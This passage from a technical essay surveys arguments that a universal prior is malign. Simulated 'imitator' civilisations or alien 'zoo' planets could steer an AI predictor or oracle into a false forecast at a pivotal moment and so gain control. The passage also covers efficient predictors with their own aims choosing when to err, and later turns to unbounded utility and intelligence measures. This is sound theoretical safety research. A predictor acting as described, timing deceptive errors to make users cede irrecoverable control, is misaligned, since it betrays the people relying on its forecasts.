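- 15 bits for a decision to sample from the important data
- 5 bits for a decision to deviate

On these figures, deviating imitators have $2^{-66}$ times the weight of the harmless program. But the critic gave wide ranges, and if the harmless program takes 100 bits and the imitators 47, both within those ranges, the imitators have more weight. Christiano replied that describing a prior inside itself takes more bits than the simplest universes do. He also argued that a program can find a conspicuous signal sent by a civilisation more easily than it can recognise an important decision. The two did not settle the question, and nobody has produced actual programs to compare.

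### Few errors, at chosen moments

The regret bound is an apparent objection to the whole argument. One reviewer of Xu's post pointed out that with enough data, no computable method beats a universal predictor in any computable world. Imitators who keep making false forecasts lose their weight, so they can't have lasting influence.

The bound limits the imitators' influence. With the totals in the table, the predictor's regret in our world never exceeds 310 bits. It loses 3.3 bits each time it gives a false outcome a probability of 90 per cent, so this can happen at most 93 times. But the imitators can forecast accurately for as long as nothing important depends on their forecasts, and during that time the data don't change their weight relative to $\nu$. A single false forecast might then be enough if it persuades the user to hand over control of something that can't be recovered.

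The reviewer conceded that nobody knows how much data would be enough, and that the guarantee doesn't cover every world. If people act on the forecasts, later data depend on them. An ideal predictor's forecasts are uncomputable, so a world that depends on them may not be in the mixture.

In a reply to an earlier post, which Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai argued that the imitators' weight need not fall over time relative to ours, because a civilisation can stop a simulation after it has deviated and use the computing power for a new one that follows our world up to the present. This can't work equally well forever, because the weights of all the deviations at all dates add up to at most 1. Wyeth reaches a similar conclusion by counting descriptions. Pivotal moments have short descriptions, of which there are few, so such moments eventually become rare. But Wyeth adds that this happens very slowly,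 and that the possibility of imitators could influence a predictor for many years.

### Planets used in place of simulations

A predictor that modelled itself as a predictor could make the anthropic update on its own. Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers whether this would solve the problem. In Taylor's example, people give a predictor sensor data and ask it to predict the next bits, which a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. The predictor is naturalised, meaning it treats itself as a physical system somewhere in the universe and tries to infer which of the systems with its data it might be.

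This removes one advantage of the imitators and gives them another. Alien civilisations can guess the sensor data and build many predictors of the same kind. They can then give these predictors the data, followed by a message that would help the aliens take over if people received it as a forecast. If the aliens build a thousand predictors and there is one real one, a predictor that assigns equal probability to being any of the 1,001 gives the aliens' message a probability of 99.9 per cent.

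Taylor argues that the aliens could use real planets if simulations were excluded for not being real. They could turn some of the many galaxies over to "zoos", planets that resemble those on which life evolves naturally. Tiny machines there would influence what the person in the sealed room writes. The predictors, people and rooms on these planets would all be physical, so the user's predictor would have nothing fake to detect.

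A natural Earth may still affect more of the universe than a zoo does, so the predictor could give more weight to predictors with more influence. Taylor doubts that anyone could define influence correctly before the predictor has learnt which parts of the universe matter. If the definition overvalues some region of space, the aliens can give their zoos access to that region.

A commenter thought that an agent with the right goals wouldn't need such a definition. It could accept that it is probably in a zoo and still act as if it were on the real Earth, where its actions matter most. But if the agent learns its goals by predicting and observing a human teacher, the aliens can corrupt those predictions instead. Taylor agreed that this only moves the problem to another level.

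### An oracle that doesn't use the universal prior

Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the malign-prior argument doesn't depend on the universal prior. Suppose people build an honest, superintelligent oracle, and an alien civilisation demands territory from them. They ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve of their choice ten years later if they go to war, and how likely if they give in. Ordinary evidence favours war, which they would almost certainly win.

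The oracle reasons that short simulations of an oracle at such a moment take little compute, so there may be millions of them for each real case, and it is probably in one. It then estimates that most simulators' values are closer to the aliens' than to ours. Such simulators would show it a satisfied president if it had favoured surrender and a dissatisfied one if it had favoured war. So the oracle forecasts that the president will approve of surrender.

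Matolcsi finds two sources of the error. First, the oracle and the people have different evidence about whether they are in a simulation. A farmer whose land goes to the aliens can reasonably doubt that anyone would simulate a farmer to influence an oracle, but the oracle needn't believe that the farmer exists. Second, the people asked for the wrong quantity. They wanted to know which choice was better, but the oracle only reported what it was most likely to observe. That report gives no extra weight to the possibility that they are not in a simulation, in which case the choice matters far more.

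The prior is needed when the universe is infinite, because then there are infinitely many copies of the oracle on both sides and their numbers can't be compared. A universal prior weights each copy by the number of bits needed to describe it. Matolcsi regards the two arguments as otherwise the same, and thinks questions about very small Turing machines have mostly been a distraction.

Unlike an argument that simply counts simulations, a universal mixture adds up the weights of the addresses that lead to the copies, and the number of short addresses is limited. If one copy already has a very short address, a trillion further copies may add little. If all the copies are equally hard to find, a thousand times as many have roughly a thousand times the combined weight. Counting simulations therefore doesn't establish how much weight a universal mixture gives them.

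Matolcsi doubts the argument will matter in practice any time soon, and gives more ordinary reasons why a truthful oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on.

### Limits on computing time

Imitators need enormous amounts of computation, because their universe has to run until life evolves and they then have to simulate ours. A speed prior penalises a program by the logarithm of its running time, so in base 2 each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the penalty. Such a prior might favour a quick model of the street in front of the camera over any simulation of a universe.

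Taylor doubts that a speed prior is enough, because a program could reason about imitators without simulating them. A short and fast program might treat the data as coming from some physics and estimate the chance that Earth is in a zoo. A commenter asked how the program could know what the aliens want to print without simulating them, and the page contains no answer. Xu reports Evan Hubinger's separate argument that even a fast program can be malign. To solve a task quickly, the program may search for a second program to do the work, and requiring that second program to be as fast as possible might make the whole process slower.

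One can also exclude every program above a fixed length or running time. A limit on computation removes the imitators described by Christiano, and a commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out that a bound on errors still holds relative to any predictor within the limits. Another replied that such limits would usually also exclude the direct hypothesis, an exact simulation of our universe. The remaining hypotheses would be efficient predictors, and some of them might have aims of their own and choose when to make errors.

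### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth originally thought that if a universal predictor gives serious weight to the possibility that it is in a simulation, then so should we, and the imitators aren't exploiting any mistake. Conversations at a conference on agent foundations changed this view. A universal predictor doesn't start by assuming that it is running on a computer. Under its prior, its data might equally come from inside a star or from a cloud of dust. The direct hypothesis has to use bits to place the sensor on something that makes decisions, whereas we already know that any predictor in our universe is part of that universe.

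The imitators' hypothesis needs no extra bits for most of this information, because the imitators have no interest in influencing stars. Wyeth therefore reduces the question to whether the imitators' laws of physics are more complex than a pointer to our planet. The answer isn't clear, but Wyeth thinks the pointer can't take many more bits than the laws. Intelligent life evolves under those laws and fills the imitators' universe, so describing intelligence should take few extra bits once the laws are given. A description of intelligence then makes our planet easy to pick out.

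Wyeth compares the argument to a religious one. A thinking being might find it surprising that it isn't a rock, and conclude that a thinking creator made the world with it in mind. Wyeth used to think a universal predictor would reject this reasoning because adding a creator makes the theory more complex. But a predictor that gave a low probability to being inside a robot may give the creator hypothesis more weight than we would.

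Wyeth still has many reservations about the argument. It requires the imitating universe to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly soon, and contain enough computing power for the simulations. Its inhabitants must care about influencing other possible universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. Our own universe must be computable and preferably simple, and whoever uses the predictor must be able to reason about the imitators. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". Any robot could run only an approximation of the prior, and the argument may not apply to that approximation.

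## How to weigh a situation's prior probability against its structure

A designer who agrees with Wyeth that imitators probably won't cause trouble in practice still has to decide how much a small chance of serious trouble should count. The same decision arises for every look-alike. The designer can consider only the situation's prior probability, require guarantees that hold in every environment, or weigh the situation by what is at stake in it or by how much they care about it. These standards can lead to opposite verdicts on the same predictor.

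### Counting only the prior weight

The simplest method is to multiply the loss in each environment by that environment's prior weight. The predictor at the noisy pump lost 40 bits in a look-alike of weight $2^{-40}$, so the product is

$$40\times 2^{-40}\approx 4\times 10^{-11}\ \text{bits}.$$

That is negligible. For an agent, whose value lies between 0 and 1, the product can't exceed the weight itself, which is about $10^{-12}$.

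A single product is a poor guide, though, because any environment with a long enough description has a tiny weight. We need to add up the products for all the environments that share a weakness. If environments of weight $2^{-40}$ each together hold 1 per cent of the prior, they contribute 0.4 bits, about ten billion times as much as one of them alone.

Over the whole prior, with the usual weights, the total is infinite:

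$$\sum_\mu w(\mu)\log_2\frac{1}{w(\mu)}=\infty .$$

The delayed look-alikes of one simple law are enough to show this. Let $\mu_n$ be the environment that prints $n$ 1s and then only 0s. A short program can produce it from $n$, so its weight is at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$. As *Information vs Dimension* (2024) notes, $2^{-K(n)}$ is in turn at least a constant times any computable probability distribution on the natural numbers. The numbers $1/(n\log_2^2 n)$, from $n=2$ onwards, have a finite sum, so they form such a distribution after rescaling. Hence, for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1,

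$$w(\mu_n)\ \ge\ \frac{c}{n\log_2^2 n}.$$

The quantity $x\log_2(1/x)$ increases with $x$ as long as $x$ is below about 0.37, and at most two environments can have a larger weight than that. In all the other terms, we can replace the weight with its lower bound. The logarithm is then at least $\log_2 n$, which gives

$$w(\mu_n)\log_2\frac1{w(\mu_n)}\ \ge\ \frac{c}{n\log_2^2 n}\cdot\log_2 n=\frac{c}{n\log_2 n}.$$

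The sum of these terms grows without limit, but extremely slowly. Over the first $10^{100}$ values of $n$, it reaches only about $4.3c$.

*The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (Tadaki, 2008) contains a more general theorem. If the loss is a computable function $f(K)$ of complexity that grows without limit, however slowly, its average under the weights $2^{-K}$ is still infinite. Suppose instead that the total were a finite number $d$. Dividing every term $f(K)2^{-K}$ by $d$ would then give a new set of weights that a program could approximate from below. The weights $2^{-K}$ are at least a constant fraction of any such set, so $f(K)$ would be bounded, which contradicts the assumption that it grows without limit.

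The average regret is infinite here, although the infinite sum alone doesn't prove it, because the terms $\log_2(1/w)$ are only upper bounds on regret. It follows from Hutter's bounds on doubt, which show that the predictor gives the first 0 after $n$ 1s a probability of order $2^{-K(n)}$. The predictor therefore loses $K(n)$ bits, up to an additive constant, and by Tadaki's theorem the weighted sum of these losses is infinite.

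An infinite average regret is less alarming than it sounds, because the regret in each environment is finite and the average after $t$ bits of data is at most $t$ bits. We can also still compare two predictors whose averages are both infinite. If a designer specialises a predictor with $q=1/1024$, its loss never exceeds the original's by more than 10 bits, so its average disadvantage is at most 10 bits.

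Whether the sum is infinite also depends on the weights. If the $n$-th environment in a list has weight $2^{-n}$, every environment still has a positive weight, but the sum is 2 bits. Discounting improbable environments slightly more than in proportion to their weight, by multiplying by $w^{1.01}$ instead of $w$, also keeps the sum finite, at less than 54 bits.

A more serious weakness is that this method cannot detect a bad prior. AIXI maximises the weighted average by definition, so even an agent with a dogmatic prior gets the highest possible score when its own prior supplies the weights.

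### Guarantees that hold whatever the prior

Someone who distrusts every prior can look for a rule that works in all environments. One example, from an online debate about statistics, is a machine that makes biased coins. Each coin lands on its favoured side with probability 0.9, and the machine may set the favoured sides in any way. An observer sees one toss of each coin and has to say which side it favours. If she always names the side that came up, with 90 per cent confidence, she will be right about 90 per cent of the coins in the long run. The mix of heads-favouring and tails-favouring coins doesn't matter, because nine tenths of each kind will land on their favoured side.

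An observer who follows this rule never learns from earlier coins. If every coin favours heads, a sensible person will notice that 90 per cent of the tosses are heads and start answering "heads" every time. The observer keeps answering "tails" for one coin in ten. A Bayesian who thinks that each coin is equally likely to favour either side, independently of the others, gives the same answers, because $0.9\times0.5/0.5=0.9$. So the rule amounts to a prior under which earlier coins carry no information about later ones.

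Suppose someone reveals each coin's favoured side after the guess. If all the coins favour heads, the fixed rule loses an average of 0.469 bits per coin, or 469 bits over a thousand coins. A universal predictor that gives "always heads" a weight of $2^{-10}$ loses at most 10 bits in total.

One participant compared the fixed rule to a minimax strategy, which secures the best possible result against the worst possible opponent. The statistician Abraham Wald formalised this connection between statistics and games. A player who tries to profit from a weak opponent takes risks that a minimax player avoids. Those risks matter here if the machine's owner can calculate the observer's forecasts. Suppose the observer is 99.9 per cent sure that the next coin favours heads, and the owner supplies one that favours tails. Even if the toss shows tails, the odds in favour of a heads coin only fall from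 999 to 1 to 111 to 1, so the observer still answers heads and is wrong. The owner can repeat this whenever the observer's confidence exceeds 90 per cent, but she can do nothing against the fixed rule.

Another participant replied that if a malicious universe is the right thing to expect, a Bayesian will expect it. A forecaster can protect herself with very little extra loss by giving half her prior weight to the hypothesis that each coin is an independent even chance. Her total log loss is then at most 1 bit more than that of the fixed rule, which always forecasts 1/2. This holds for every sequence of coins, including one that an opponent computes with an oracle. The opponent can erase any lead she has gained over the fixed rule and put her at most 1 bit behind it.

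This doesn't work for an agent. The usual class contains a Hell that gives no reward whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same worst-case value, 0. Comparing each policy with the best policy in the same environment doesn't help much. Suppose one of a thousand doors leads to Heaven, the rest lead to Hell, and the agent can open only one. It can guarantee itself an average value of 0.001 by choosing at random, and no policy can guarantee more.

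The case for worst-case guarantees is strongest when somebody else picks the situation. If environments were drawn at random from the prior, one with a weight of $2^{-40}$ would come up about once in a trillion cases. But an opponent who would profit from the predictor's mistakes will choose a situation where it errs, if she can find one and bring it about. If there is one chance in a thousand that such an opponent exists, and she would pick at random from a thousand weak points, each weak point comes up about once in a million cases. Weighing situations by their probability still works here, but the prior has to take the opponent into account and give the weak points these higher probabilities.

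The opponent can exploit a look-alike that already exists. In the late 1990s, a group of people worked out the pseudorandom generator used to shuffle the cards in an online poker game. Pseudorandom shuffles closely resemble fair ones, and a player who assumes the deck is fair may never notice a difference. The group only had to find a game where this assumption was wrong. Nobody searches in the same way for bridges that are badly predicted, so the prior may be a reasonable guide to how often they occur.

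### Weighing the stakes

A wrong forecast about a coin toss and a wrong forecast about a flood can incur the same loss in bits, so someone who cares about consequences has to multiply each environment's weight by what is at stake there. An environment of weight $2^{-40}$ then matters as much as a nearly certain one if the stakes are about a trillion times as high.

When we measure loss in bits, very improbable environments count for less as their weight $w$ falls, because $\log_2(1/w)$ grows more slowly than $w$ shrinks. This doesn't hold for money, because a gambler who knows the true environment can turn \$1 into about $1/w$ dollars, and multiplying this by $w$ gives \$1. An environment of weight $2^{-4000}$ therefore contributes about as much as one of weight $2^{-40}$.

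If the stakes can grow faster than the weights shrink, expected utility may not exist at all. This is a theorem of de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, and it has three conditions:

- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and a program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's code. The usual weights meet this condition.
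- The agent's utility depends only on the sequence of its perceptions.
- A program that sees only the beginning of a sequence can sometimes certify that the utility will be at least some number, whatever comes next, and there is no limit to the numbers it can certify.

An agent that wants the number on a screen at noon tomorrow to be as large as possible meets the last two conditions, provided the screen can show any number. By the theorem, the expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If the utility also has no lower limit, in the same certifiable sense, the expected utility is always undefined.

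De Blanc's proof uses a function $B(n)$, the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs prints before halting. This function exceeds every computable function infinitely often. One can turn the program that prints $B(n)$ into an environment that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far and then shows it perceptions worth at least $B(n)$. The construction is mechanical, so a program can calculate a lower bound on the environment's prior probability. The reciprocal of that bound is a computable function of $n$, so $B(n)$ exceeds it infinitely often. The probability times the utility is therefore at least 1 for infinitely many environments, and the expected utility sum cannot converge.

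The environments in this proof look like whatever world the agent seems to be in and differ from it only later. They agree with all the agent's observations, so Bayes' rule never lowers their probability. The agent also perceives the same things in them whatever it does, so they make the expected utility of every policy meaningless without giving the agent a reason to prefer one policy over another.

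The thought experiment Pascal's mugging involves a similar problem. A stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous benefit in return, without any evidence. If the story adds 100 bits to the description of the world, its probability falls by a factor of about $10^{30}$. But the stranger can name a benefit far larger than $10^{30}$ in a few words, and a still larger one if the victim refuses. In de Blanc's theorem, the prior already contains a hypothesis for every such promise, so no stranger is needed.

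*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises a related argument by Robert Aumann for bounded utility. If utility had no ceiling, then however small the chance of winning, some prize would make the gamble preferable to a long and happy life. The paper notes that this argument counts against unbounded utilities but not against infinite ones. If a long and happy life has infinite utility and nothing is infinitely better, nobody has to accept the gamble.

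De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) states that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. Other options are a smaller class of environments, or a utility function that depends on the world instead of the agent's perceptions. De Blanc calls the assumption that utility depends on perceptions the most philosophically questionable in the paper, because it is like caring about our perception of our friends instead of the friends themselves.

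De Blanc's last suggestion is to use an uncomputable utility function, such as the complexity of everything the agent perceives. This function is unbounded, but de Blanc says its expected value is finite. That is correct for the paper's example prior, which gives the $i$-th program a weight proportional to $2^{-i}$. With the usual weights, however, the average complexity is infinite by Tadaki's theorem, so an uncomputable utility function isn't a reliable remedy.

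AIXI already has bounded utility, since its value never exceeds 1, so a mugger whose story has a weight of $2^{-100}$ can add at most about $10^{-30}$ to the expected value of any action. But an agent whose utility is close to the bound has little reason to prevent or achieve anything further, and somebody has to choose the bound. Neither bounding utility nor ignoring all probabilities below one in a billion helps with the dogmatic prior, under which an ordinary loss has a 99 per cent probability.

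The stakes of a situation also depend on how much the decision-maker can change. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, considers people who seem to be living in the critical millennium when their species either spreads through space or dies out. He thinks that even a one-in-a-billion chance that an advanced civilisation uses a billionth of its resources to simulate such people would be enough for the simulated people to vastly outnumber the real ones. Yet he says he mostly acts as if he were not in a simulation.

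Influence could justify this. Suppose a forecaster is 99.9 per cent sure that she is in a short simulation, but her decision matters a million times as much if she isn't. Multiplying the probabilities by the stakes gives 0.999 for the simulation and 1,000 for the real world, so she should base her decision almost entirely on the real world. By the same reasoning, an improbable look-alike can be the most important environment to get right. But if influence has no upper limit, de Blanc's theorem becomes a problem again.

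### The prior as a measure of how much one cares

A decision-maker who maximises expected utility uses probabilities and utilities only in products. If one world has probability 0.9 and a stake of 1, and another has probability 0.1 and a stake of 9, both products are 0.9. Two worlds with equal probabilities and stakes of 1.8 would lead to the same decisions. More generally, for any positive function $g$,

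$$\sum_x P(x)\,U(x)=\sum_x \big[P(x)\,g(x)\big]\cdot\Big[\frac{U(x)}{g(x)}\Big],$$

so one can move a factor from the utility to the prior, rescaling if necessary, without changing any choice of policy. Whether utility is bounded therefore depends partly on how we divide the products. A bounded utility function can become unbounded when we move a factor, though the sum stays finite.

Betting odds mix probability and value in the same way. In one of Matolcsi's examples, the odds people accept on hyperinflation are a bad measure of how likely they think it is, because ten dollars would be worth very little if it happened. He also considers bets on chocolate in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. Each time she wakes, she chooses between getting chocolate if the coin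 landed heads and getting it with probability $p$. If eating it twice is twice as good as eating it once, she is indifferent at $p=1/3$. If the second, identical experience adds nothing, she is indifferent at about $p=0.382$. So the probability we infer from her choice depends on how she values repeated experiences.

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai considers four accounts of what the prior weights of possible worlds could mean:

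- Only one world is real, and the weights express beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights express beliefs about which one we are in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much we care about each one.

All four accounts have a problem with arbitrariness. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, but anyone who inspects a universal prior can learn which universal machine its designer used, and that information must have come from somewhere. Wei Dai leans towards the fourth because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

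If this is right, a designer who gives $\nu$ almost all the weight hasn't necessarily made a mistake when a look-alike turns out to be real. She may have chosen in advance to accept larger losses in the look-alike in return for better results in $\nu$. In that case, the look-alike's prior weight already reflects how much she thinks it should count, and there is no further question about how much to discount it.

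A critic objected that people could then choose to care about worlds in which all their wishes come true. Wei Dai replied that people don't have such preferences. Someone with a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real probably wouldn't spend all her money on lottery tickets, which suggests that she already cares more about simple worlds. The critic agreed that this was a good point, but added that wishing had failed in the past. That failure is a reason to believe something about the world one is in, and is hard to see as a fact about one's values.

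Matolcsi gives a more everyday example of the difficulty, in which a friend says there is a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. The estimate is reasonable on a universal machine with Bigfoot built in, but Matolcsi doesn't want to treat it as a matter of taste, like a preference for vanilla ice cream. If prior weights only measure how much we care about different worlds, the friend hasn't made an error before looking, because his estimate just means that he cares a great deal about worlds with Bigfoot next door.

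In the discussion of the dogmatic prior, one participant rejected the fourth account altogether. They argued that we live in only one universe, so a prior is good to the extent that it gives this universe a high probability. They wanted to maximize the product of all the probabilities they ever assigned to events that then occurred.

This is a sensible goal for a forecaster, since it is the same as minimising log loss in the true environment. But nobody can calculate the product before the data arrive, and choosing between priors in advance requires a prior over priors. For an agent, the goal isn't sufficient. As long as the agent follows its policy $\pi$, the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon=0.01$ gives its observations 0.505 times the probability that the original mixture gives them, which adds less than 1 bit of log loss over the agent's whole life. The two priors are therefore almost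 equally good by the participant's standard, yet the dogmatic one can make the agent miss almost 99 per cent of the available reward.

### Scores that average over environments

One might hope to avoid these disagreements by testing a system in a very wide range of environments and reporting a single score. Legg and Hutter (2005), in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, define intelligence informally as a general ability to achieve goals in many different environments. The formal measure in *Universal Intelligence*, by Legg and Hutter (2007), is an agent's average value, with more weight on simpler environments:

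$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\mu w(\mu)\,V^\pi_\mu = V^\pi_\xi .$$

AIXI gets the highest possible score if its prior matches the test's. Leike and Hutter prove three results about what can happen when the priors differ.

For any test, some universal prior gives AIXI a score as close as you like to the lowest possible. The proof uses a dogmatic prior to make AIXI imitate a computable policy with a very low score.

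One can also keep AIXI as it is and change the test. Given AIXI's first action, one can define an environment where that action leads to Hell and every other action leads to Heaven. If this environment gets 99 per cent of the weight in the test, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99.

Finally, every computable policy comes within any chosen margin of the top score on some test. This includes the policy of doing nothing.

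An agent's score also may not show how the agent earned it. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can score well by memorising what AIXI would do for the first $k$ steps, because discounting makes later rewards nearly irrelevant. If each reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, an enormous table covering 459 steps brings the agent within 0.01 of AIXI's score on any test, whatever it does afterwards. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of universal machine.

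Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, had already shown how one environment can dominate the score. He starts with an ordinary universal machine and builds another on which the one-bit program "1" runs a chosen environment $\mu$. Programs that start with between one and ten 0s followed by a 1 never halt, and programs that start with eleven 0s run as they would on the old machine. The environment $\mu$ then has a weight of one half, and all the others together have less than 0.001. Therefore

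$$\tfrac12 V^\pi_\mu\ \le\ \Upsilon(\pi)\ <\ \tfrac12 V^\pi_\mu+0.001 .$$

If $\mu$ is a designer's favoured hypothesis, an agent that fails in every one of its look-alikes loses less than 0.001 points.

Hibbard's second result concerns the opposite extreme, in which no environment dominates. He considers finite machines that never return to the same state, and gives equal weight to all machines with the same number of states. Every agent then gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards (0.5 if the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1). This is because for every machine that gives one reward in a certain state, another gives a different reward there and is otherwise identical. The agent can't tell them apart before it reaches that state, and it never returns there.

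Hibbard also questions whether a test should give simple environments more weight. Solomonoff's theory treats programs as answers and favours shorter ones, but a test of intelligence uses programs as questions. Longer programs are harder questions, so one could argue that they should count more. However, weights can't keep increasing with program length across an infinite class, because infinitely many positive weights with a finite sum must shrink towards zero. For any margin, a finite number of environments therefore determines all but that margin of an agent's score.

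His own proposal is to write the test environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, and to set lower and upper limits on program length. The lower limit prevents a few very short programs from dominating the score. Within these limits, a designer can give longer programs more weight than shorter ones, so that complicated look-alikes count for more than the simple laws they resemble. The upper limit excludes any look-alike whose exceptions take too long to describe, so an agent could fail in all of those without lowering its score.
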